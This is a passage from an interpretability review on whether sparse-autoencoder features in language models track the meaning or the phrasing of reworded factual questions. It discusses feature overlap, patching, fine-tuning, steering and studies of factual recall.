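The 8% recovery is puzzling, because restoring a feature that hardly changed between the wordings should hardly move the vector, and the recovery should be close to zero. Perhaps the controls received larger changes than the description suggests, or the margin is sensitive to very small ones. Either way, features that barely changed are a weak control. A better control would shift the vector by the same distance in other directions, or restore other features that had changed a great deal.

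Sadanandan and Behzadan tried 16 prompts about a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on one image to find out what feature 3818 responds to. The feature's average strength was 344.5 for four questions about whether the condition was present, such as "Is there radiographic evidence of pneumothorax?", and exactly zero for four about ruling it out, such as "Can you rule out pneumothorax?". They concluded that the feature separates questions about presence from those about exclusion.

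That reading does not explain the case they patched. Both questions about pleural fluid ask whether something is present, yet the feature was off for one and strongly on for the other. The same happened in two control pairs. The feature was off for "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" but had a strength of 185 for "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?". It was also off for "Is there evidence of mass?" but had a strength of 140 for "Can you see a tumor?". The feature may respond to a mixture of question form, vocabulary and medical finding. Four prompts of each kind, all about one finding, could not separate these influences.

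The model gave the same answer to both wordings in each of the 30 control pairs, yet feature 3818 changed substantially in three of them, so a large change in the feature doesn't always reverse the answer. The researchers compared this with ten random features, none of which changed noticeably, and found a statistically significant difference. But a random feature in a sparse dictionary is usually inactive on any given prompt, so the comparison mainly shows that feature 3818 is active more often in this kind of question. To link the feature to changed answers, we would need to know how often it changed in the 158 pairs where the answer flipped. If it also changed in about 10% of those, it would have little to do with flips in general.

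The patch is reasonable evidence that feature 3818 influenced one answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that it is a single case and present it as a demonstration of the method. They chose a pair in which both the feature and the margin changed dramatically, so the typical recovery may well be lower. The questions also concern the contents of an X-ray, whereas the Australia question depends on a fact stored in the model's weights, so a feature that interferes with the first task may not interfere with the second.

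### The best place to fix the problem

Feature 3818 is at layer 17, so Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned layers 15 to 19 to make the model's answers more consistent. They used LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices without changing the original weights. They first used 500 pairs of questions to train the model only to give both wordings the same probabilities of yes and no. The model learned to answer yes to every question, so its answers were perfectly consistent but no more accurate than chance.

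Adding a reward for correct answers solved this. On the 158 test questions, the share of flipped answers fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and the average difference in margin between wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, which could be noise.

The researchers then compared different groups of layers on a separate set of 355 examples, where the average difference in margin started at 1.87:

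| Layers fine-tuned | Average difference in margin | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% |

All three versions eliminated flips on this set, but training the early layers reduced the margin differences most, more than training the layers identified in the feature analysis. The early group covers 11 layers and the middle group five, although they have similar numbers of trained parameters (4.8 and 4.4 million). Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early changes prevent the sensitivity to wording from developing. This is plausible because two wordings that reach layer 17 as more similar vectors will probably activate more similar features there.

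The fine-tuning result is consistent with the patching result, because a feature can pass on the effect of a rewording even if the best place to remove that effect is earlier in the model. But the fine-tuning's success is not evidence that feature 3818 was responsible, because training layers far from it also worked. A more direct test would check whether the feature's activation still differs between wordings after fine-tuning the early layers.

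### Strengthening many features at once

In *LF-Steering*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make answers more consistent by steering the model, which means changing its features while it runs, without retraining it. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old model by current standards.

To choose a layer, they trained a classifier on each layer's vectors for 500 pairs of equivalent prompts, to predict whether the model's two answers would agree. The classifiers did best in the middle and final layers (17 to 32) and reached only about 65% in the early ones. They then trained a TopK autoencoder on the best layer, with 65,536 features, 192 of them active at a time.

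Next they collected 500 pairs in which the model answered the original prompt correctly and the rewording incorrectly. For each feature, they averaged the size of the change at the last token:

$$g_i=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{(u,v)}\big|z_i(u)-z_i(v)\big|$$

Here $z_i(u)$ and $z_i(v)$ are the feature's strengths on the original and the rewording. Features with an average change above 0.1 became the key features. When a new prompt activated a key feature, the method increased that feature's strength by $20\,g_i$.

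The table gives average accuracy over all wordings, then a measure of consistency. For the yes/no reading questions (RobustBOOLQ), the consistency measure is the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, so lower is better. For the two sets of factual questions from PopQA, the measure is the average cosine similarity between answers, so higher is better.

| Test | Original model | Feature steering |
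|---|---|---|
| Yes/no reading questions | 46.4%, spread 10.55 | 66.4%, spread 3.39 |
| Facts about sport | 50.8%, similarity 0.79 | 64.4%, similarity 0.78 |
| Capitals | 73.3%, similarity 0.73 | 75.2%, similarity 0.83 |

The reading questions improved most, and the choice of features mattered there. Randomly chosen features gave 51.1% accuracy and raised the spread to 16.59, while a randomly chosen layer gave 58.4% accuracy. But the original model's 46.4% is below the 50% expected from guessing if the two answers were equally common, so some of its errors may have come from the answer format. One of the key features fires on instructions such as "Kindly answer 'yes' or 'no'", and strengthening it could help the model follow them.

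The factual results are more mixed. Accuracy on questions about sport rose by almost 14 points without any gain in consistency. Answers about capitals became more similar, but breaking the vector into features added little for this relation. A simpler method that adds one average vector to the same layer, without an autoencoder, did almost as well (75.0% accuracy and 0.81 similarity).

The method also does not test whether lost features cause wrong answers. It strengthens only key features that the prompt has already activated, so a feature that a rewording has switched off stays off. Because $g_i$ averages the absolute size of the change, it is always positive, so the method strengthens features that were more active on the failed wording as well as those that were more active on the successful one. Feature 3818 in the X-ray case was active on the failed wording, and a rule like this would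 have strengthened it further.

One example from Yang and colleagues bears directly on the Australia question. A key feature that they label "location-related questions" fires on both "What is Ireland's capital?" and the reworded "The capital city of Ireland is what?". It also fires on "What is the capital of North Carolina?", so it can't be what makes the model answer "Dublin". All three questions contain "capital", so the feature might respond to that word alone.

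### A safety classifier instead of an answer

Mei and Ma covered far more features and prompts than either of these studies, but they measured effects on a classifier instead of the model's answers. They introduced the redistribution sensitivity score to find features that respond reliably to a given kind of change in the prompt. For each prompt, it selects up to 20 features with the largest average change, provided that each responds to at least four of five variants and moves in the same direction at least 80% of the time. On new variants, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features from the same candidate pool.

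In all 27 autoencoders, as with dropout, added context and formats had a larger effect on these reliable changes than small edits did. The next table shows the overlap between whole active sets alongside the share of verdicts that changed in the safety classifiers for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Change to the prompt | Mean Jaccard | Verdicts changed, Gemma | Verdicts changed, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
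| Unrelated sentence added | 0.38 | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Competing task added | 0.36 | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Instruction about the reply added | 0.39 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Format wrapper added | 0.38 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Punctuation added | 0.69 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| Word replaced | 0.78 | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Feature overlap poorly predicts how many verdicts change. The four larger changes switched off roughly three times as many features as the two small edits, but on average they changed only about 1.5 times as many verdicts for Gemma and 1.3 times as many for Llama. For Llama, added punctuation changed slightly more verdicts than a format wrapper, despite a much higher overlap. This comparison is rough because the overlap figures average over all 27 autoencoders and come from different prompts.

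A few features accounted for much of the effect of prompt changes on the classifiers. Mei and Ma reset the selected features, typically about 20, to their values on the original prompt, which removed 72% of the errors that appeared after the prompt changed. Those features also explained about 60% of the variance in how far the classifiers' scores moved. The same number of features that were generally unstable across prompts explained only 1% or 2%. So the features that change most often may not be the ones that matter for a particular decision.

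Mei and Ma measured these effects only in the classifiers. They did not put the restored features back into the language model, so the experiment does not show whether the model would have answered differently. A classifier of this kind is likely to be more sensitive to feature changes than the model is, because the features are its only input. It may also use information that the model does not use when it writes a reply.

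Verdicts that were closer to the boundary before the prompt changed were more likely to fail repeatedly, and this probably holds for factual answers too. When a case that failed repeatedly was compared with one that did not, the failing case had the smaller starting margin 86% of the time for Gemma and 90% for Llama. Adding the changes in the selected features to the starting margin as a predictor raised these figures to 94% and 96%. A study of factual questions should therefore record the margin on the original wording, because a small shift can reverse a near tie and even a large shift may not change a confident answer.

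### Reading overlap and answers together

Each pair of wordings falls into one of four groups, and each group leaves more than one explanation open:

| Overlap | Answers | What it may mean | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Same | The model uses much the same features for both wordings, or the shared features have nothing to do with the fact | Compare with a question about another country |
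| High | Different | A few features, or something outside the active set, decided the answer | Patch the whole vector, then only the features that differ |
| Low | Same | The lost features follow phrasing or were near their cutoffs, or different features lead to the same answer | Restore the lost features and switch off the new ones |
| Low | Different | The model needed the lost features, or the rewording changed the question, or the model barely knows the fact | Check the paraphrase, then restore the lost features |

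If the model represented the fact in the same way under both wordings, we would expect high overlap and the same answer, but this result is weak evidence on its own. A model that answers "Sydney" to every question about Australia would also fall into this group. With yes/no questions, two unrelated guesses agree half the time.

When overlap is high but the answers differ, the cause can be a single feature that differs, a change in strength that the Jaccard score ignores, the part of the vector that the autoencoder misses, or a difference that arises in later layers. Yu and colleagues traced one such failure in Qwen2.5-3B by checking at each layer whether the vector favoured the first token of the correct answer or that of the wrong one. With the original wording, the vector favoured the correct answer more strongly in the later layers. With the paraphrase, it shifted towards the wrong answer.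 In such a case, features from a middle layer could be much the same for both wordings even though the answers later diverge.

Rewording a question probably often changes many of the active features without changing the answer, because many features sit close to their cutoffs. If the lost features were irrelevant to the answer, restoring them or switching off the features that replaced them should barely change the margin. If switching off the replacements makes the model stop giving that answer, that would be good evidence that the model reaches the same fact through different features when the question is reworded.

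Pairs with low feature overlap and different answers would turn up even if overlap and answer changes were unrelated, so finding such pairs isn't enough to show that lost features cause errors. Suppose the answer changes in 150 of 1,000 pairs. If there were no connection, the half of the pairs with lower overlap would contain about 75 of those changes. If it contained 110, low overlap and answer changes would be correlated, and restoring the lost features in those 110 pairs would show how much of the correlation is causal. None of the studies discussed here measured both overlap and the model's own answers on the same reworded factual questions.

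## Does the model represent the fact or the phrasing?

Even if the two Australia questions share most of their features, and patching shows that some of those features help produce the answer, none of them has to represent the whole fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The shared features could instead represent the country, the relation "capital of", the answer "Canberra", or the question format.

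A model may reuse the same features for two wordings of "What is the capital of Australia?" without having a single feature for the fact that the capital is Canberra. The shared features could be separate ones for Australia and for capital cities. "What is the capital of Australia's largest trading partner?" probably activates those features too, although the answer is Beijing. A list of active features doesn't record which relation applies to which country. The connection to Canberra could lie in the weights of later layers, which the list doesn't include.

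### What a feature for the whole fact would look like

A researcher can look for a whole-fact feature with four prompts that combine two countries with two relations. Let $z(r,s)$ be a feature's score, before any cutoff, for relation $r$ and country $s$. The interaction between them is

$$\delta = z(\text{capital, Australia}) - z(\text{capital, Canada}) - z(\text{currency, Australia}) + z(\text{currency, Canada})$$

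It is zero if the country and the relation contribute separately to the score, and large if the feature responds to one particular combination.

| Invented feature | Capital, Australia | Capital, Canada | Currency, Australia | Currency, Canada | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| capital cities | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| question format | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Canberra | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
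| "Canberra is Australia's capital" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The last two rows are identical, so this test can't distinguish a feature for Canberra from a feature for the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital. The control question about Lake Burley Griffin can, because only the first should respond to it.

The scores need to come from before the cutoff because the cutoff can make a feature that adds up two cues look like a whole-fact feature. Suppose a feature gains 1.5 from "Australia" and 1.5 from "capital", with a cutoff of 2. Its scores on the four prompts are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so $\delta$ is zero. Only the first score clears the cutoff, so its activations are 3, 0, 0 and 0, and $\delta$ computed from them is 3. The feature would probably also fire on the question about Australia's trading partner, which contains both cues.

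### How a model retrieves a fact

Whether we should expect a whole-fact feature depends on how models recall facts. Much later work builds on the account that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements with the last part missing, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the correct completion by 18.6 percentage points on average. They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one vector to its original value each time.

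Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at this token came from the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in an encoding of the subject and add memorised properties of it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. To test this, they changed the weights of one MLP layer to insert a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris.

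In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information reaches the last token by blocking that token from attending to chosen words in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers.

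"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" describes recall in three steps. First, early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the representation of its last token. Next, information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. Attention then extracts the requested attribute from the subject representation. This kind of extraction occurred in about 70% of the predictions studied.

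The enrichment step could mislead feature studies, because features active at the subject's last token may reflect the subject in general rather than the fact being asked about. Geva and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary words that scored highest for the vector at that token. In the upper layers, close to half of them also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". A feature for Canberra could therefore be active at the token "Australia" whatever the question is, along with features for Sydney and the Australian dollar.

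### Knowledge neurons and their critics

In 2022, Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" depends on a handful of MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer and left other words largely unaffected. If knowledge were that local, a feature that represents a whole fact would be quite plausible.

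In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search method to grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". The method located grammatical number as neatly as it had located facts, so finding a few influential neurons is not good evidence that they store knowledge.

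Niu and colleagues also tested whether editing a fact changes the model's answers to equivalent questions. If an edit makes the model name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome (symmetry). If an edit changes the model's answer about who treats a toothache, it should also change the answer about who treats tooth pain (synonymy). They report that existing editing methods failed both tests, and conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

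I'm cautious about the second half of that conclusion. An edit made at one place in the network may not resemble what ordinary training produces, so a brittle edit is weak evidence that the original fact was brittle too. The evidence against each fact being stored in a single location is stronger, and newer work adds to it.

### What the 2026 studies change

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process a subject's tokens before the model can answer. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they copied the name's vectors from one layer into all later layers and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". Across 2,000 prompts per model, that layer averaged between 4 and 5 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and around 8 in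 Qwen3 8B, which has 36.

Next, they searched for layers the model could skip when processing the name. At the skipped layers, they substituted activations from a prompt about another person, such as Bill Gates, so that those layers provided no useful information. The model usually needed several layers to process the name, but often not all the layers up to the point where the answer became available. When the search could also use later layers, it found a different set of layers that was sufficient in 80% of cases for Llama and 83% for Qwen.

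So the same fact can be available through more than one sequence of layers. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not use these alternatives in an ordinary run, but their results still make it risky to treat one feature at one layer as the place where the model stores a fact.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) describes a separate kind of redundancy in prompts where a date determines the right answer, such as "Who was prime minister in 2010?" In four models, the date influenced the answer both by changing the vector at the subject and by passing information directly to the last token. Most queries used both routes, their contributions added up, and the balance varied from query to query. Two wordings of one question could in principle also differ in this balance, which would change some features without changing the fact.

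### When the country reaches the last token

Of these results, the one in Agarwal's *Relation Before Entity* (2026) has the most direct consequences for reading features at the last token. He ran fill-in-the-blank prompts through four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and replaced the vector at the last token with one from another prompt. Suppose the original prompt is about the capital of France. If the replacement comes from a prompt about the language of France and the model answers "French", the replacement changed the relation. If it comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan and the model answers "Tokyo", it changed the country.

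Agarwal counted a kind of replacement as effective from the first layer where it worked more than 40% of the time for two tested layers in a row.

| Model | Layers | Relation takes effect | Country or other subject takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

With a stricter threshold of 50%, the gaps shrank from 10–16 layers to 4–10, but the order stayed the same. The information about the country was in the model all along. In early and middle layers, replacing the vector at the country's token changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, while replacing the last token's vector almost never did.

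A control showed that the middle-layer replacements transferred the relation without the country, rather than copying an answer. When Agarwal put a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France, the model said "French" in 79% to 86% of cases at the best layer and "Japanese" in at most 11%.

If questions work the same way, a study that reads only a middle layer at the last token could miss the country. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What is the capital of Canada?" might share nearly all the features that matter there, so the fact effect from the control prompts would be small. Information about the country would still be present at the token "Australia", so the small effect would not mean that the model had ignored it. A middle layer is still a reasonable place to start, but the curve should continue well into the later layers, and the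 researcher should also read features at the subject.

These experiments measure control over the answer, so they could miss an Australia feature that is active at the last token of a middle layer but doesn't yet have much effect on the answer. Agarwal also tested fill-in-the-blank prompts rather than natural questions, so the layer numbers may not apply to questions.

In late layers, the replacement vector may carry the answer itself rather than just the country. When a vector from the prompt about the language of Japan was inserted into late layers of the capital-of-France prompt, the model tended to produce "Japanese". If the vector had supplied only the country, the model should have produced "Tokyo". For a question about Australia's capital, the important shared feature in late layers could therefore be one for Canberra rather than one for Australia.

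### Why word order might matter

In the first Australia question, "capital" comes before "Australia", while in the second it comes after, so the vector at "Australia" can contain information from "capital" only in the first. That wording allows the model to retrieve Australia's capital while processing the country's name. With the second wording, the model has to retrieve more general information about Australia and select the capital later.

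*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that this kind of mixing can matter, though in a different kind of model, one that fills in masked words and can use text on both sides. Attention in the first layer mixed the wording of the relation into the vector at the subject. Letting the subject's tokens attend only to the relation at that layer preserved 84% of the effect the study measured.

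For left-to-right models, the evidence so far suggests that word order makes a small difference. Hochman and colleagues compared prompts such as "The mother tongue of X is" with "X's mother tongue is" and found no strong trend. When the name came first, the necessary processing of it ended later in Llama but not in Qwen, and the sample was small. Geva and colleagues found that, in both word orders, information about the relation reached the last token before information about the subject did. We can therefore reasonably expect similar features at the end of both Australia questions, even if the features at "Australia" differ.

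### The case for shared meaning

The strongest reason to expect features to follow meaning comes from comparing texts that share almost no words. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model maps different languages, and even code and images, into a common space in its middle layers. They compared the last-token vectors of 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations in four models. Translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences, and the difference was largest in the middle layers.

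When Llama-3 read Chinese text, its internal vectors between about layer 17 and layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. The Chinese word became more likely than the English one only at the end. A Chinese-dominant model showed the reverse pattern with English text. Changing the common space in one language or format predictably altered the output in another, so the model seems to use that space.

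Arithmetic gives a closer analogy to factual questions. Wu and colleagues compared "5+3" with "five plus three", the same problem in another form, and with "two plus six", a different problem with the same answer. Both had vectors more similar to that of "5+3" than expressions with a different value did. The second result is ambiguous for our purposes. "5+3" and "two plus six" have only the answer in common, so vectors can become similar because the model is computing the same answer rather than because it represents the two questions as the same.

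Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced the features Claude 3.5 Haiku used to complete "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP layer's output. All three versions used shared features for smallness and for opposites, along with separate features for the language of the reply. Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features made the model answer with a synonym in each language.

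The researchers also measured overlap on translated paragraphs, dividing the number of shared features by the number active in either version. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. They counted features active anywhere in a paragraph, so their scores aren't comparable with scores measured at a final token. Still, their results fit well with the overlap that Karne found between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases.

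This is good evidence that models reuse parts of a meaning across very different wordings. In the Anthropic example, these parts are an operation, the input it applies to, and an output language. The corresponding parts of the Australia question would be "capital of", "Australia" and the form of the reply. So even the best evidence for shared meaning favours the view that models represent a fact with a combination of reusable features, rather than a single feature for each fact.

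### The case for phrasing

Some evidence from training suggests that what a model learns about a fact depends on the phrasing. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that go from B to A. For example, a model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to say whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is. If the model had learned a representation of the fact that was independent of its wording, it should have been able to answer both questions.

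*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* attributes the reversal curse partly to the architecture of left-to-right models. Such a model stores a fact under the subject and whatever precedes it, because the vector at the subject cannot contain words that come later. Training on a fact in one direction therefore doesn't let the model look it up from the other end. A model can still learn both directions if its training text contains both, as it surely does for Australia and Canberra.

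The reversal curse is also weaker evidence about rewording than it first seems. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" have different answers, so they aren't paraphrases. A model could fail on the second question and still use the same features for every wording of the first. The curse shows that a model can sometimes recall the mother from the son but not the son from the mother, which doesn't establish that the stored fact is tied to a particular sentence.

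The second finding is more directly about wording. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, also from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and then taught them to answer questions about some of the people. Models trained on only one wording of each biography could reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about the other people. Models trained on several wordings answered most of these questions correctly.

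They also found that when the training biographies used varied wordings, a simple probe could read a person's attributes from the vector at the person's name. With a single wording, the probe could usually read an attribute only near the point in the biography where it was due to appear. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which the model first collects facts about a subject at the subject's last token. The result suggests that the model has to learn to store facts this way, and that varied training text helps.

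Whether a model represents the fact or the phrasing may depend on the fact. Training data includes thousands of wordings of the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, so the features for it could be largely independent of phrasing. The features for a fact that appeared on a single web page might remain tied to the sentence that stated it. A researcher could test this by measuring how much the features overlap across rewordings for well-known and obscure facts, after checking that the model can answer both kinds of question. Lower overlap for the obscure facts would support the idea, although obscure names also tend to split into more tokens, which could itself reduce overlap.

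### Features for content and features for the task

A question activates some features that represent its subject and others that represent what the model should do with it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind "value-like" and the second "pointer-like". A feature for Paris is value-like because it stands for the same thing in any text, while a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word is pointer-like because which word that is depends on the prompt.

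The researchers studied one layer of Gemma-2-2B with three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features. To find value-like features, they used prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and replaced feature values with those from a prompt about Tokyo. They looked for features that could change the answer to "Japan" this way without affecting other attributes of Paris, such as its language. To find pointer-like features, they ran tasks such as copying random words, following made-up rules and translating single words, and kept the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and consistently across prompt templates.

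The pointer-like sets had only 4 to 78 features each, but switching them off reduced accuracy. With the TopK autoencoder, accuracy fell from 100% to 72.9% when the 14 translation features were switched off, and to 98.2% when equally active features chosen at random were switched off instead. For the word-classification task, switching off nine features reduced accuracy to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% for random ones. So features can help the model get the right answer without carrying any information about the subject. For the Australia questions, a feature for "reply with the name of a city" could be active on both wordings, and removing it could make both answers wrong.

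None of the pointer-like features appeared in the value-like sets, and chance doesn't explain this. The largest pointer-like set had 78 features, and the corresponding value-like set contained a fifth of the dictionary, so about 15 features would be expected to overlap by chance. But the selection methods probably explain much of the separation. Swapping the value of a feature that is equally active on the Paris and Tokyo prompts changes nothing, so the first method can't select that feature, even if the model's answer depends on it. Hoang and colleagues rightly caution that their result doesn't divide the whole dictionary into two kinds of feature.

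For factual questions, this suggests sorting the shared features before interpreting an overlap score. Features active on nearly all questions probably reflect the format. Features active on capital questions about every country probably reflect the relation, and features that can change an answer about Australia into one about Canada when swapped probably reflect the country. "Capital of" is partly an operation the model applies to a country and partly knowledge, because the result depends on facts the model learned in training. The translation task has the same mixture, and Hoang and colleagues classify it as a hybrid.

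The study also tested whether a feature has the same effect across contexts. The researchers switched off one feature at a time in up to 64 contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next words changed. Very few features changed the scores in one consistent direction. Among the value-like features with enough data, 14 of 1,167 did so with the TopK autoencoder, and the share was even smaller with the other two autoencoders. About a third of the TopK features had effects with a simple structure that involved several directions.

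A feature that is active on both wordings of a question may therefore affect the two outputs differently. Its effects may be more consistent across two wordings of one question than across the varied city prompts in this experiment, because the two wordings are more alike. Researchers can easily check this by switching off the shared feature under each wording and comparing how much the preference for Canberra over Sydney changes.

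### From shared features to knowing the fact

High overlap shows that the model represents the same fact under both wordings only if the shared features, taken together, identify this fact and no other. If the question about Australia's trading partner activates the same features, they don't identify a single fact. Overlap with the Canada and currency questions shows how much of the shared set is specific to the country or to the relation, but even if the set includes features for both, that doesn't show that the model has combined them correctly.

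Suppose the model does combine the country and relation features, so that both wordings lead it to look for the capital of Australia. It knows the capital only if its weights also connect this request to Canberra. A model whose weights connect the request to Sydney could have the same country and relation features. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn, about features related to deception, that knowing about lies is different from being capable of lying and from actually lying.

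A Canberra feature that is active on both wordings seems to show that the model represents the fact, but only if the question's relation, "capital of", activated it. Models collect many facts about a subject at its last token, so the word "Australia" might activate the feature on its own. If the feature is equally active on "What is the currency of Australia?", it reflects an association with the country and is little evidence of whether the model knows which city is the capital. The evidence is much stronger if the feature is active at the last token of both capital questions and inactive on the currency question.

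Correct answers to both wordings provide evidence that features can't, but they don't show how far the knowledge extends. The model might answer "Canberra" to both and still fail on "Canberra is the capital of which country?" or "In which city does Australia's parliament meet?" Whether such a model knows the fact depends on how we define knowledge. Niu and colleagues require symmetry and the ability to substitute synonyms, which is a much harder standard to meet than consistent answers to direct questions. I don't think feature overlap can settle which standard is right, so researchers should choose one before looking at the features.

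Low overlap does not prove that the model represents only the phrasing, because the model may reach the same fact in more than one way. Hochman and colleagues' alternative paths and the two routes in the study of dates both suggest this. The model may also still represent the country at the country's own token when a researcher reads the last token. Before concluding that a rewording has lost the fact, the researcher should look for it at the subject and in later layers, and test whether replacing "Australia" with "Canada" changes the answer under both wordings.
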